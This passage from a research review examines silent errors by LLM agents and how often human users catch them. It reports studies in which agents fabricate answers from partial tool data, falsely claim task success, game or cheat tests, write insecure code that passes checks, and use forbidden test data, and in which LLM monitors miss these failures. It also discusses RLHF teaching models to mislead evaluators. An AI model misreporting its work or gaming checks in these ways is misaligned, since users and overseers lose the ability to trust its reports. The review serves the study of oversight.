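A recent study offers qualified support for the idea that a good early record can hide a later decline. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first became familiar with an aid that was either 75% or 90% reliable. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without any announcement, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had got worse.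 Over 100 trials, participants were as likely as not to report a drop of about 2.5 points if the aid had started at 75%, and a drop of about 4.6 points if it had started at 90%.

Tan and colleagues suggest that people who expect an aid to be good dismiss its early errors as chance. But in their fitted model, a typical participant reported a decline that had not happened about 31% of the time with the aid that started at 75%, and about 9% of the time with the one that started at 90%. When there was a real drop of 10 points, the typical participant reported it about 91% and 94% of the time, respectively. Users of the better aid were therefore slower to suspect small declines, but they raised far fewer false alarms and were just as good at catching large declines. They were also well placed to notice a decline, since they knew that the aid might deteriorate, verified its individual outputs,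 and had the job of watching for a change.

### Seeing no failure and missing a failure

In most of these designs, the aid worked until the researchers made it fail. It had made no errors for the Berlin students whose trust rose over three blocks. Fifteen correct diagnoses in a row are good evidence that an aid is reliable, so some increase in trust was reasonable. In the model's terms, the error rate was zero until the last diagnosis, so the detection rate could make no difference. The experiment compares people who saw a failure with people whose aid had not failed. It has no group whose aid failed early without their noticing, and such a group would have been hard to create because the simulator's alarm stayed red after a wrong repair.

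The final wrong diagnosis came closer to testing how an unnoticed error affects trust. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the diagnosis, before a failed repair could reveal the error, and the students then rated their trust once more. Neither paper reports separate ratings for students who missed the error and students who caught it. Only five of the students who missed it were in the longer groups, so a comparison would have meant little anyway.

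The flight simulation is the important exception. Its routine failed between two and seven times every 10 minutes. Participants with a constant routine overlooked many of those failures for well over an hour and did not become as watchful as the other group. This supports the weak form of the claim about unseen errors, that people who miss failures have no reason to become more careful. But Parasuraman and colleagues give no trust ratings in their 1992 report, so the study offers no evidence for the strong form, that each missed failure adds to trust.

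### How much checking is enough

Parasuraman and colleagues treated poor detection as a sign of complacency. Moray and Inagaki, in *Attention and complacency* (2000), objected that people can miss failures even when they divide their attention as well as possible. In the flight simulation, for example, an overlooked fault lasted 10 seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds and never misread them would still miss about half the faults. Glancing every 10 seconds would catch them all, but it would take 60 glances per block to find as few as two faults, and every glance takes the eyes off the tracking task. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed fault is. A low detection rate therefore does not establish complacency. To establish it, a researcher has to work out how often people should have looked and measure how often they did.

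The flight simulation contains a partial answer to this objection. The constant and alternating routines missed the same number of malfunctions on average. The group with the alternating routine found more of these missed malfunctions and was not significantly worse at tracking or fuel management, so the group with the constant routine was probably checking too seldom.

Other researchers have tried to calculate how much people should monitor automation. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model of a flight simulation with one automated task, which assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In the model, the best way to sample the displays did not depend on the automation's reliability. When the researchers applied the model to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties.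 But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

The Berlin experiments also compared students' checking with a norm, which Manzey and colleagues connect to Moray and Inagaki's work. For each type of fault, they determined which readings a student needed to verify the diagnosis, usually two to four, and scored the students against that list. Students without an early failure fell 8% short. The norm assumes that every diagnosis deserves a full check. The students' instructions required this, but nobody weighed the effort of a check against the harm it would prevent.

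Hidden errors make this calculation go wrong even for a user who does it carefully. Suppose that a check takes five minutes and finds half of all errors, and that each missed error adds five hours of work. Checking then saves time overall only if more than about 3.3% of tasks contain an error. A user whose system gets 5% of tasks wrong should therefore check every task. But if that user has noticed only a fifth of the errors so far, they have seen a failure rate of 1%, and on that evidence they would be right to stop checking. This is complacency by the definition used here, but urging the user to be more diligent would not correct their estimate of the failure rate.

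## How LLM agents produce errors that look like success

In the experiments above, an aid's error was a wrong diagnosis or a warning light that stayed off. An LLM agent can make an error early in a long task, build on it, and then describe the result as fluently as if everything had gone well. The error often starts in a tool that returns bad data without an error message.

### From a truncated read to a finished report

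Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a test environment where they could make an agent's tools fail on purpose and compare its final answer with the correct one. In one case, the agent had to total the revenue in a set of records. The right answer was $48,750, and the agent got it wrong as follows:

1. The agent asks a tool to read the records. The tool returns only half of the rows, but it gives no error message, and the rows it does return are genuine.
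2. The agent takes these rows for the complete data.
3. It adds them up correctly and gets 32,000.
4. It reports "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00".

The total is about a third too low, but nothing in the message would make the user doubt it. Even a user who read the log would find a successful read followed by correct addition. To catch the error, they would need to know roughly what the revenue should be, or how many rows the source contains. Reading the data again with the same tool would not have helped, because the researchers had set this fault to recur. The agent needed another way to get the data, which every task provided.

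Automated checks have trouble with this kind of error too. Kaynar and colleagues gave the agents a monitor that combined a second LLM with code that looked for unsupported figures and redid simple sums. Across all types of fault, the monitor cut the share of runs that ended in a fabricated answer from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the tool returned partial data, the share fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The LLM part of the monitor usually relied on an error message, and there was none. The code check passed because the sum was correct for the rows the agent had received. The Royal Majesty's position alarm stayed silent for a similar reason, since it compared two positions calculated from the same sensors.

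### Agents respond to error messages more than to wrong data

Kaynar and colleagues ran four agents on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs with a fault. They counted an answer as fabricated if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. The last column of this table divides the fabricated answers by all failures:

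| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed less than half as often as the smallest Llama model, but a larger share of its failures looked like successes. A user who missed every failure that looked like a success would see Claude Haiku 4.5 fail in 18% of these runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 27%. They would prefer Claude Haiku 4.5, although DeepSeek-V4 was right more often. The e × d model predicts this reversal when agents differ in how visible their errors are.

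The type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model did, though neither explained much. When the operating system denied permission to open a file, agents acknowledged the failure in 78.1% of runs and fabricated an answer in 15.3%. In a test that kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only the tool's reply, agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result, and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. Agents fabricated much less often with the empty result than with the partial data, even though neither came with an error message.

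Kaynar and colleagues call this process "silent ingestion". The agent accepts faulty data the first time a tool returns it, without retrying or flagging a problem. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Telling agents never to fabricate a value reduced fabrication overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%, but not when the data was partial (38% before, 40% after). An agent that treats half the rows as the whole dataset has no indication that its answer is fabricated.

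*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents react to a bad result. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and most trials included one fault. Some faults produced an error message. In others, the tool call succeeded but returned an altered value, for example a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of trials with an altered value.

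The 58.8% figure may overstate detection, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly. It may also understate detection, because Kraishan relied on what the agents wrote, so an agent that detected a problem but didn't mention it was counted as missing it. Adding an instruction to check every tool result made no measurable difference in the one pair of models that received it.

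The altered values had little effect on what the agents did. The agents left files, bookings and other records in the same state as a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials, while two fault-free runs matched each other in 63.3%. Kraishan points out that a wrong value the agent only reads can change what it reports without changing what it does. A user who trusts the report can therefore be misled even when every action was correct.

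It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when agents had to act without first writing out their reasoning. But Kraishan found that models built to reason at length before acting noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models. The two results are compatible because Kraishan told all the agents to work step by step, so the ordinary models could also reason in their messages. Some written reasoning may help an agent catch bad data, while longer private reasoning may add nothing.

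### Claiming success after failing

An agent can also falsely report success when all its tools have worked. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated their reservation and refunded $686, when the database has no record of either. The paper analyzes 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. Software had already compared each final database with the correct one and found 1,730 failures. Advani sorted these by the agent's closing message, using lists of phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot". Human review of 200 cases matched the sorting 91.5% of the time.

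Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, though the paper's introduction gives a range of 44% to 52% for the two. About one in ten of all airline and retail conversations ended in a false claim of success. A customer who believed all of these claims and noticed every other failure would think the airline agents failed about 12% of the time, when they actually failed 22% of the time.

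In the third domain, telecom, false success made up only 3% of failures (15 cases). The simulated customer in this domain could also act on the system and verify its state, for instance while troubleshooting a phone. Perhaps an agent is less likely to claim success when the other party can see that the problem remains. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain where the customer had this access, and it may differ from the others in many other ways.

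The rate of false success also varied widely between models, making up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length. Advani found that the Qwen model's reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

For a second test, Advani used AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. At the end of a run, the agent records either "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 75.8% were marked "success". In a typical false success, the agent looked things up, such as past payments or favorite songs, then declared the task complete without changing anything. False success was most common among failures on the easiest tasks, at 88.2%, compared with 70.1% on the hardest.

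The 75.8% figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and from only two agent designs. Advani left out two other designs because they recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. Advani also excluded runs that stopped without recording a status. Counting those runs as failures would lower the rate, because they contained no false claim.

Asking another LLM to review the agent's work did not reliably catch false successes. Advani had five LLMs judge tau2-bench runs under several sets of instructions. The best judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one only 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The judges seemed to take confident closing language as evidence that the agent had completed the task. A simple statistical classifier trained on the wording of earlier runs reached about 83% on new tasks, so the text contains signs of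 false success that the judges missed.

### Code that passes its tests

Passing tests can make a coding agent's faulty code look successful. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave security-related Python tasks to seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini. In 170 of 1,030 valid runs (16.5%), the code passed the available functional checks but had a security flaw that the researchers confirmed by hand.

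One task involved a program that built a system command from user-supplied text, so an attacker could add their own commands to the text. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. The tests used only harmless text, so they passed. Of all the confirmed cases, 48.2% left out a protection that the code needed, 30.6% introduced a new vulnerability, and the rest had an inadequate defense. Some of the systems included an LLM code reviewer, but it did not stop these failures.

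These errors go unnoticed only by someone who treats passing tests as proof of security. A security specialist could find the flaw by reading the code, whereas no amount of expertise would reveal the rows missing from the revenue report. Bai and colleagues reviewed by hand only the code that an automated scan or a risk score had flagged, so the count of 170 excludes any flaws that both methods missed.

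### Why the rates cannot be compared

The figures from these studies describe different events in different groups of runs:

| Study | Error counted | Runs included | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | Agent claims success but the database shows failure | Failed runs | 36% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Agent records "success" but the task failed | Failed runs with a recorded status, two agent designs | 76% |
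| Kaynar and colleagues | Agent states a wrong or unsupported answer as fact | All runs with a deliberate tool fault | 17% |
| Kraishan | Agent does not treat an altered value as a problem | Runs in which the tool returned an altered value | 41% |
| Bai and colleagues | Code passes its tests but is insecure | All valid runs on security tasks | 17% |

Which study found the higher rate depends on whether the rate is a share of all runs or of failures. Kaynar and colleagues' 17% can't be compared directly with Advani's 36% on tau2-bench, because the first is a share of all runs and the second a share of failures. As shares of failures, the rates are 32% and 36%, but as shares of all runs they are 17% and 6%, which makes Kaynar and colleagues' rate almost three times Advani's.

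The studies would not be comparable even if they used the same denominator. Kaynar and colleagues tried to break a tool in each of these runs, whereas the tau2-bench agents failed without such interference. The studies also used different models, some of them long out of date, and different ways of deciding what counts as an error. Kraishan likewise warns against comparing figures across studies of tool faults.

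These rates don't measure how often agents make silent errors in daily work. Estimating that from a fault experiment also requires knowing how often tools fail in practice. For example, if a tool returns partial data in 1% of tasks and the agent fabricates an answer in 38% of those, it fabricates an answer in about 0.4% of all tasks. That could still do a lot of damage if each error is serious.

### Silent failures in a system in daily use

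*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines failures in a personal assistant that Wu built and uses. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarizing notes and research papers, and sends Wu the results through messaging apps. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while all the automated monitoring indicated that the system was healthy. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

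The strangest of them began with a single malformed character in text from the web. It crashed the program that was preparing a request to an LLM, so the request arrived incomplete and the receiving software rejected it with an error message. A logging function then wrote the message to the channel that the next program read for results, and that program stored the error text as findings from Wu's notes. Another LLM, which looked for common themes in the findings, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models). The system sent this to Wu as a routine digest. Unlike the revenue example, where the agent never received an error message, this failure produced one, but ordinary software had turned it into data before the last LLM saw it.

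An error can also look like success even when no LLM invents anything. In one case, the LLM call that produced a weekly review failed, and a fallback program assembled leftover headings into something that looked like a review and recorded the LLM call as successful. The result was plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

People found roughly 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow or an analysis that never arrived. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none of them, partly because a failure caught by a test would not have counted as silent. A reader who knows what the output should look like can still suspect a silent error.

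However, the 70% figure is the share of known failures that a person found, not the share of all failures. If Wu's system had another 22 undiscovered silent failures, the figure would stay the same but the true detection rate would halve. Wu was also an unusually well-prepared user who had built the system and set aside half an hour a week to review its output critically.

### How training can favor errors that evaluators miss

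Some silent errors may be a by-product of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If evaluators mistake a wrong answer for a right one, it gets the same reward, so training doesn't discourage it.

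Suppose a model makes 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones in every 100 answers, and evaluators catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. If training removes each type of error in proportion to how often evaluators catch it, one obvious error and eight subtle ones remain. The true error rate falls from 20% to 9%, but the share of errors that evaluators catch also falls, from 55% to about 28%. Evaluators now see 2.5 errors per 100 answers instead of 11, so the model seems more than four times as reliable when it is only about twice as reliable.

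In this example the model has still improved, and evaluators miss 6.5 errors per 100 answers instead of nine. Training does harm if a convincing wrong answer is easier to produce than a right one, because the model can then earn more reward by making its errors more persuasive. Evaluators may fall for such errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who assessed LLM answers became less likely to verify the details once an answer seemed useful and on topic.

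Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the harmful version with models that are now several generations old. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge each model's output from before and after RLHF. People had three minutes per question, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. They had 10 minutes per program and could run their own tests.

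RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers to questions rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For incorrect programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests.

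In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the question-answering experiment. Wen and colleagues' code had cut the passages so short during training that about 86% to 88% of questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could not recognize a right answer. Since the model in training usually could not find one either, training could reward little except persuasive argument.

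Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the experiment with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little but still did not show that pattern. The full passages seem to explain the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the other changes may explain why the misleading behavior disappeared.

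This leaves the 2024 experiment as weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, where they found that training had also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions. A program earned full reward there by passing the two easiest tests, so one that failed on harder cases could earn as much as a correct one. The result shows what can happen when the reward covers only what a hurried evaluator would check. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from their users.

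In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI agents that do safety research. They expect training on human approval to shift the agents' mistakes toward those reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as giving a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer used to looking for human mistakes might never check for that. The argument concerns future research agents, and the paper does not measure how often such mistakes happen.

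### Rewarding the result but not the report

Developers also train models on tasks that software can grade, such as mathematics problems and programs with tests. These tasks leave no human evaluator to fool, but rewarding correct results does not by itself teach a model to admit its failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on a puzzle that required combining four numbers to reach a target. They used the same procedure each time and rewarded only success.

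The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted varied more widely, from 26% to 90%. They ended some of the other failures without comment, and explicitly claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the version. With a larger model trained 19 times, the range was 2% to 59%. Even tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers during training could change how often a model admitted failure.

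After training, ten of the 20 versions admitted failure more often than the model they started from and ten less often, so the training did not consistently push models toward hiding their failures. The reward did not constrain how often models admitted failure. These were small models working on puzzles, and the researchers had first taught them to report failures, so the exact ranges may not carry over to commercial agents. Still, two versions of an agent with nearly the same test scores could differ greatly in how many of their failures they report to users.

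### Newer models are not always more honest

Reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from 2026 show no steady decline in these behaviors. According to Bowkis and colleagues, who cite the companies' own reports, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45%. Impossible tasks make these behaviors more likely, so neither figure estimates how often they occur in ordinary work.

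GPT-5.6 Sol followed in June. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though the absolute rates were low. Forkast describes a case from OpenAI's report that is a false success of the kind Advani studied. The model edited a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

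OpenAI's own estimate comes closer to everyday use than the benchmark figures do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI reviewed its employees' coding tasks and found that in about one in 400, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This includes making up research results, but also unrelated problems such as uploading sensitive data without permission, so false success alone must be rarer by this count. However, the count leaves out cases that OpenAI's review missed and errors that a user would not strongly object to. The rate was higher than for GPT-5.5, so users who switched to the newer model had no reason to check its reports less.

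## How often users miss an agent's silent errors

Records of everyday use omit errors that nobody noticed, so researchers measure detection rates by giving people work with known errors and counting how many they find.

### A coding agent with planted defects

The most detailed experiment of this kind is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In it, 36 participants each completed two rounds of three short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote each function they asked for straight into the file. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs or ask the agent about it. Before moving on, they had to get the code to pass automated checks they could not see. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality, so code that passed could still break a requirement.

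Each round had three tasks. In one, the agent's code was correct. In another, it had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but still passed the checks. In the remaining one, it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. The order varied between participants.

One function had to turn a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges into a total for each member. The agent's code handled approved and cancelled charges correctly, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. For a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund, the total should be zero, but this code would return $50. Neither rerunning the example from the task description nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal the defect. To find it, the participant had to test a refund, or read the code and notice that it never subtracted anything.

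Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). The rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, but only one fixed a timetable function that wrongly merged two classes if one began just as the other ended. Participants spent longer on the timetable task on average (8.7 minutes against 6.1), so haste doesn't explain the difference. A different set of defects might have produced a much higher or lower overall rate.

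Most participants who left a defect in the code thought they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30) than when they had not (4.12). Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had fixed it. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect but not the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings afterward, so finding a defect may have made them feel they had been more thorough.

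More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no clear relationship with success, and people who often delegated long tasks to agents were no more thorough than people who rarely did.

### Where the checks failed

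Few of the failures came from people who did not check at all. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required automated checks. The 43 defects they failed to fix break down as follows:

| What the participant did | Defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
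| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Noticed the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In terms of the e × d model, participants checked 92% of these tasks (c) and noticed the defect in 32 of the 65 they checked, or about 49% (h). They therefore noticed the defect in 45% of all the tasks, slightly more than the 39% they fixed. Checking the remaining tasks equally well would have raised detection only to 49%, so better checks would have helped far more than additional ones.

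Some of the general checks were requests for the agent to check its own code, which does not always count as checking in the sense used here, so the true c is probably lower and h higher. The five participants who misread the evidence resemble the Berlin students who opened the right readings but still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

An observer would have had trouble telling good checks from bad ones. Participants took almost twice as long when they fixed a defect as when they didn't (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though part of that time presumably went on the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading. Typing speed and cursor distance did not indicate success, and neither eye tracking nor heart and breathing data from a watch did so reliably.

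### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more watchful and that a single success may be enough to undo this. They call the evidence suggestive because the 11 tasks came from six people, though the difference was still statistically significant after they adjusted for task difficulty.

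However, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the same round. If the effect of a failure had simply worn off, the success rate should have returned to about 40%, not dropped to 9%. Either one correct task made people less watchful than they had been before the failure, or those six participants did badly for some other reason. In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, students who saw one early failure kept checking more thoroughly through 20 correct diagnoses. The type of failure could explain the difference. In this study, the automated checks caught the visible failure, which may have reassured some participants that the checks would catch the next one too.

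### After the first-round results

Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. They were no more likely to check in the second round, but the share of checks that found the defect rose from 36% to 63%.

Every participant saw their results, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing them from the effect of practice. An experiment that gives outcome feedback to only some participants can. One participant said that an unexpected failure in the first round made them suspect a trap in the questions, a suspicion that might not carry over to ordinary work. The three types of task also came in the same order in both rounds, so a participant who learned that they had failed the second task could have guessed that the silent defect would be in the second task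 again, though nothing indicates that anyone did.

Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09. Participants were less overconfident in the second round, but only because their work had improved. People who learn that they missed an error may stay just as confident because they expect to catch the next one.

### Office tasks, web research and documents

Other experiments have asked people to judge a wider range of finished work. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of AI agents reviewed office tasks, such as screening CVs and sorting news articles. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged a web agent's answers to research questions. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162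 members of the public to judge details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals.

A related programming experiment, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), tested 86 programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. The table shows what share of the wrong results people recognized as wrong. The shares for the web agent and the articles are calculated from averages in the papers, and those for the articles are approximate.

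| Study | What people had besides the result | Wrong results caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, office tasks | Chat and a list of completed steps | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| | The same, plus a graph of the agent's work | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, web research | The agent's log and screenshots | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| | The same, plus a list of requirements and assumptions | 13 of 24 (54%) |
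| Irons and colleagues, articles | The full article | 74% |
| | Three relevant passages | 81% |
| | An AI's explanation of the answer | 40% |
| Kaufman and colleagues, assertions | The program and, usually, an AI's comment | 49% |

The programmers' 49% is about what they would get by guessing. They recognized correct assertions 74% of the time, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. When an agent writes its own tests, a user who cannot recognize a bad test may take a pass as proof that the code works. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old models.

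People who looked only at the finished product did worst. In the office tasks, they caught the agent's error in one session out of ten. When people without the graph compared the product with something else, such as the original instructions, they caught it in six out of ten. In the CV task, the agent had accepted a candidate from a fictional place as living in Europe. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, and assumed the agent had done the task correctly.

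The graph helped most when the instructions were at fault. In two of the four tasks, the agent followed flawed instructions, and participants caught 10 of 11 of these problems with the graph and 5 of 12 without it. They caught 5 of 12 of the agent's own mistakes with the graph and 2 of 11 without it. In one of the tasks where the agent made its own mistake, it added both old and new customer reviews to a spreadsheet when it was supposed to add only the new ones, and none of the five participants without the graph noticed. Every run had a problem, so these figures don't measure false alarms, and a participant who rejected every run would have had a perfect score.

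### When AI help makes errors harder to see

An AI's explanation can make the AI's errors harder to notice. Irons and colleagues made 30% of the answers wrong, but people who read an AI's explanation accepted 86.5% of all answers. They were also the fastest group and no less confident than the others. However, this group was at a disadvantage because they could not open the article and their explanations came from an LLM instructed to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway.

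The web agent's new display had a similar drawback. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's log recorded as met, even when the log was wrong. People caught no more wrong answers than before, but their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. These confidence figures come from only 11 such answers with each display. In an earlier test, the same agent could not find a child's ticket price in six attempts and estimated one instead. Only three of the six users noticed.

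More detail about the agent's process can also mislead users. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked another group why they had accepted wrong answers, people often said the agent's steps seemed reasonable, but reasonable steps are weak evidence that the agent carried them out correctly.

AI help seems more useful when it leads people to evidence they can inspect. In *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), reviewers had an hour to find errors that the researchers had planted in an agent-written research paper. Four reviewers who had the paper and its code found one planted error in total. Another four, who could also question an "audit agent", an LLM with access to the complete record of the research, found an average of 3.5 each. The groups were tiny, and the researchers were testing their own system. But an audit also exposed a real silent error. Some of the research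 agent's results came from test data that it had downloaded despite instructions not to.

Users can also check an agent's work before it finishes. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 16 people use a spreadsheet agent that paused after each major step so they could question or correct it. They report that users caught errors they would have missed by reviewing only the finished spreadsheet. This approach requires the user to stay with the agent while it works.

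### Warnings and professional knowledge

People can miss an AI's errors even when they know the subject and have good reason to check carefully. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals an LLM's analyses of marketing data. Each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the best three reviewers earned a bonus worth 75% of their basic pay. No flaw was obvious to everyone, and all ten people missed some of the serious ones.

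Many of these flaws could be noticed without knowing statistics. In one task, the LLM had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000, and five of the ten people noticed. In a second survey, eight of nine people noticed when the explanation set out each step separately, but only four of nine did when it also listed alternatives to each step. Most people also failed to notice that an analysis of sales peaks left out the effect of holidays, although seasonal sales are a familiar part of marketing. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, so a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

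Without a warning or a bonus, people may hardly check. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with ChatGPT, found only three attempts to verify the data. Participants mostly reacted once something looked wrong, and ChatGPT flagged none of the 42 charts the researchers considered unusable or less usable.

### Little evidence about trust over time

These experiments are better evidence about detection than about trust. In *Looks Fine to Me*, for instance, participants rated their confidence in their final code, which could reflect trust in their own checking rather than in the agent.

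Irons and colleagues measured trust in the AI that produced the answers. It averaged 5.4 out of 7 among people who read explanations, 4.1 among those who had the full article, and 4.3 among those who had passages. All three groups saw wrong answers at the same rate, but the explanation group missed the most errors and also trusted the AI most. That fits the weak form of the claim about unseen errors. But the explanations may have raised trust directly, and the extra trust may then have made people less critical. Participants rated their trust only once, after a task that took 17 minutes on average, so the ratings can't show whether trust rose as they missed more errors.

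It is also unclear whether people catch more or fewer errors in ordinary work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, which gave participants far more reason for suspicion than a mostly reliable agent would. But participants had little at stake, and one said they would have checked more in a high-stakes task. People at work may also know what the answer should look like, or discover a mistake later when a colleague or customer complains.

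Dissanayake and colleagues call for longer studies of how oversight changes as people become familiar with an agent and come to trust it. Each experiment that measured detection rates took place in a single session. These experiments show that people can miss half or more of an agent's silent errors when they first encounter them, but not whether those people would trust the agent more a month later.

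## How checking changes as people gain experience with agents

Researchers have mostly used product logs, code-review records and surveys to follow people for longer than a single session. In this data, experienced users let agents do more without approving each step. But the logs and records do not include the agents' true error rates, so it is hard to tell why people check less or whether checking less is a mistake.

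### More automatic approval, but also more interruptions

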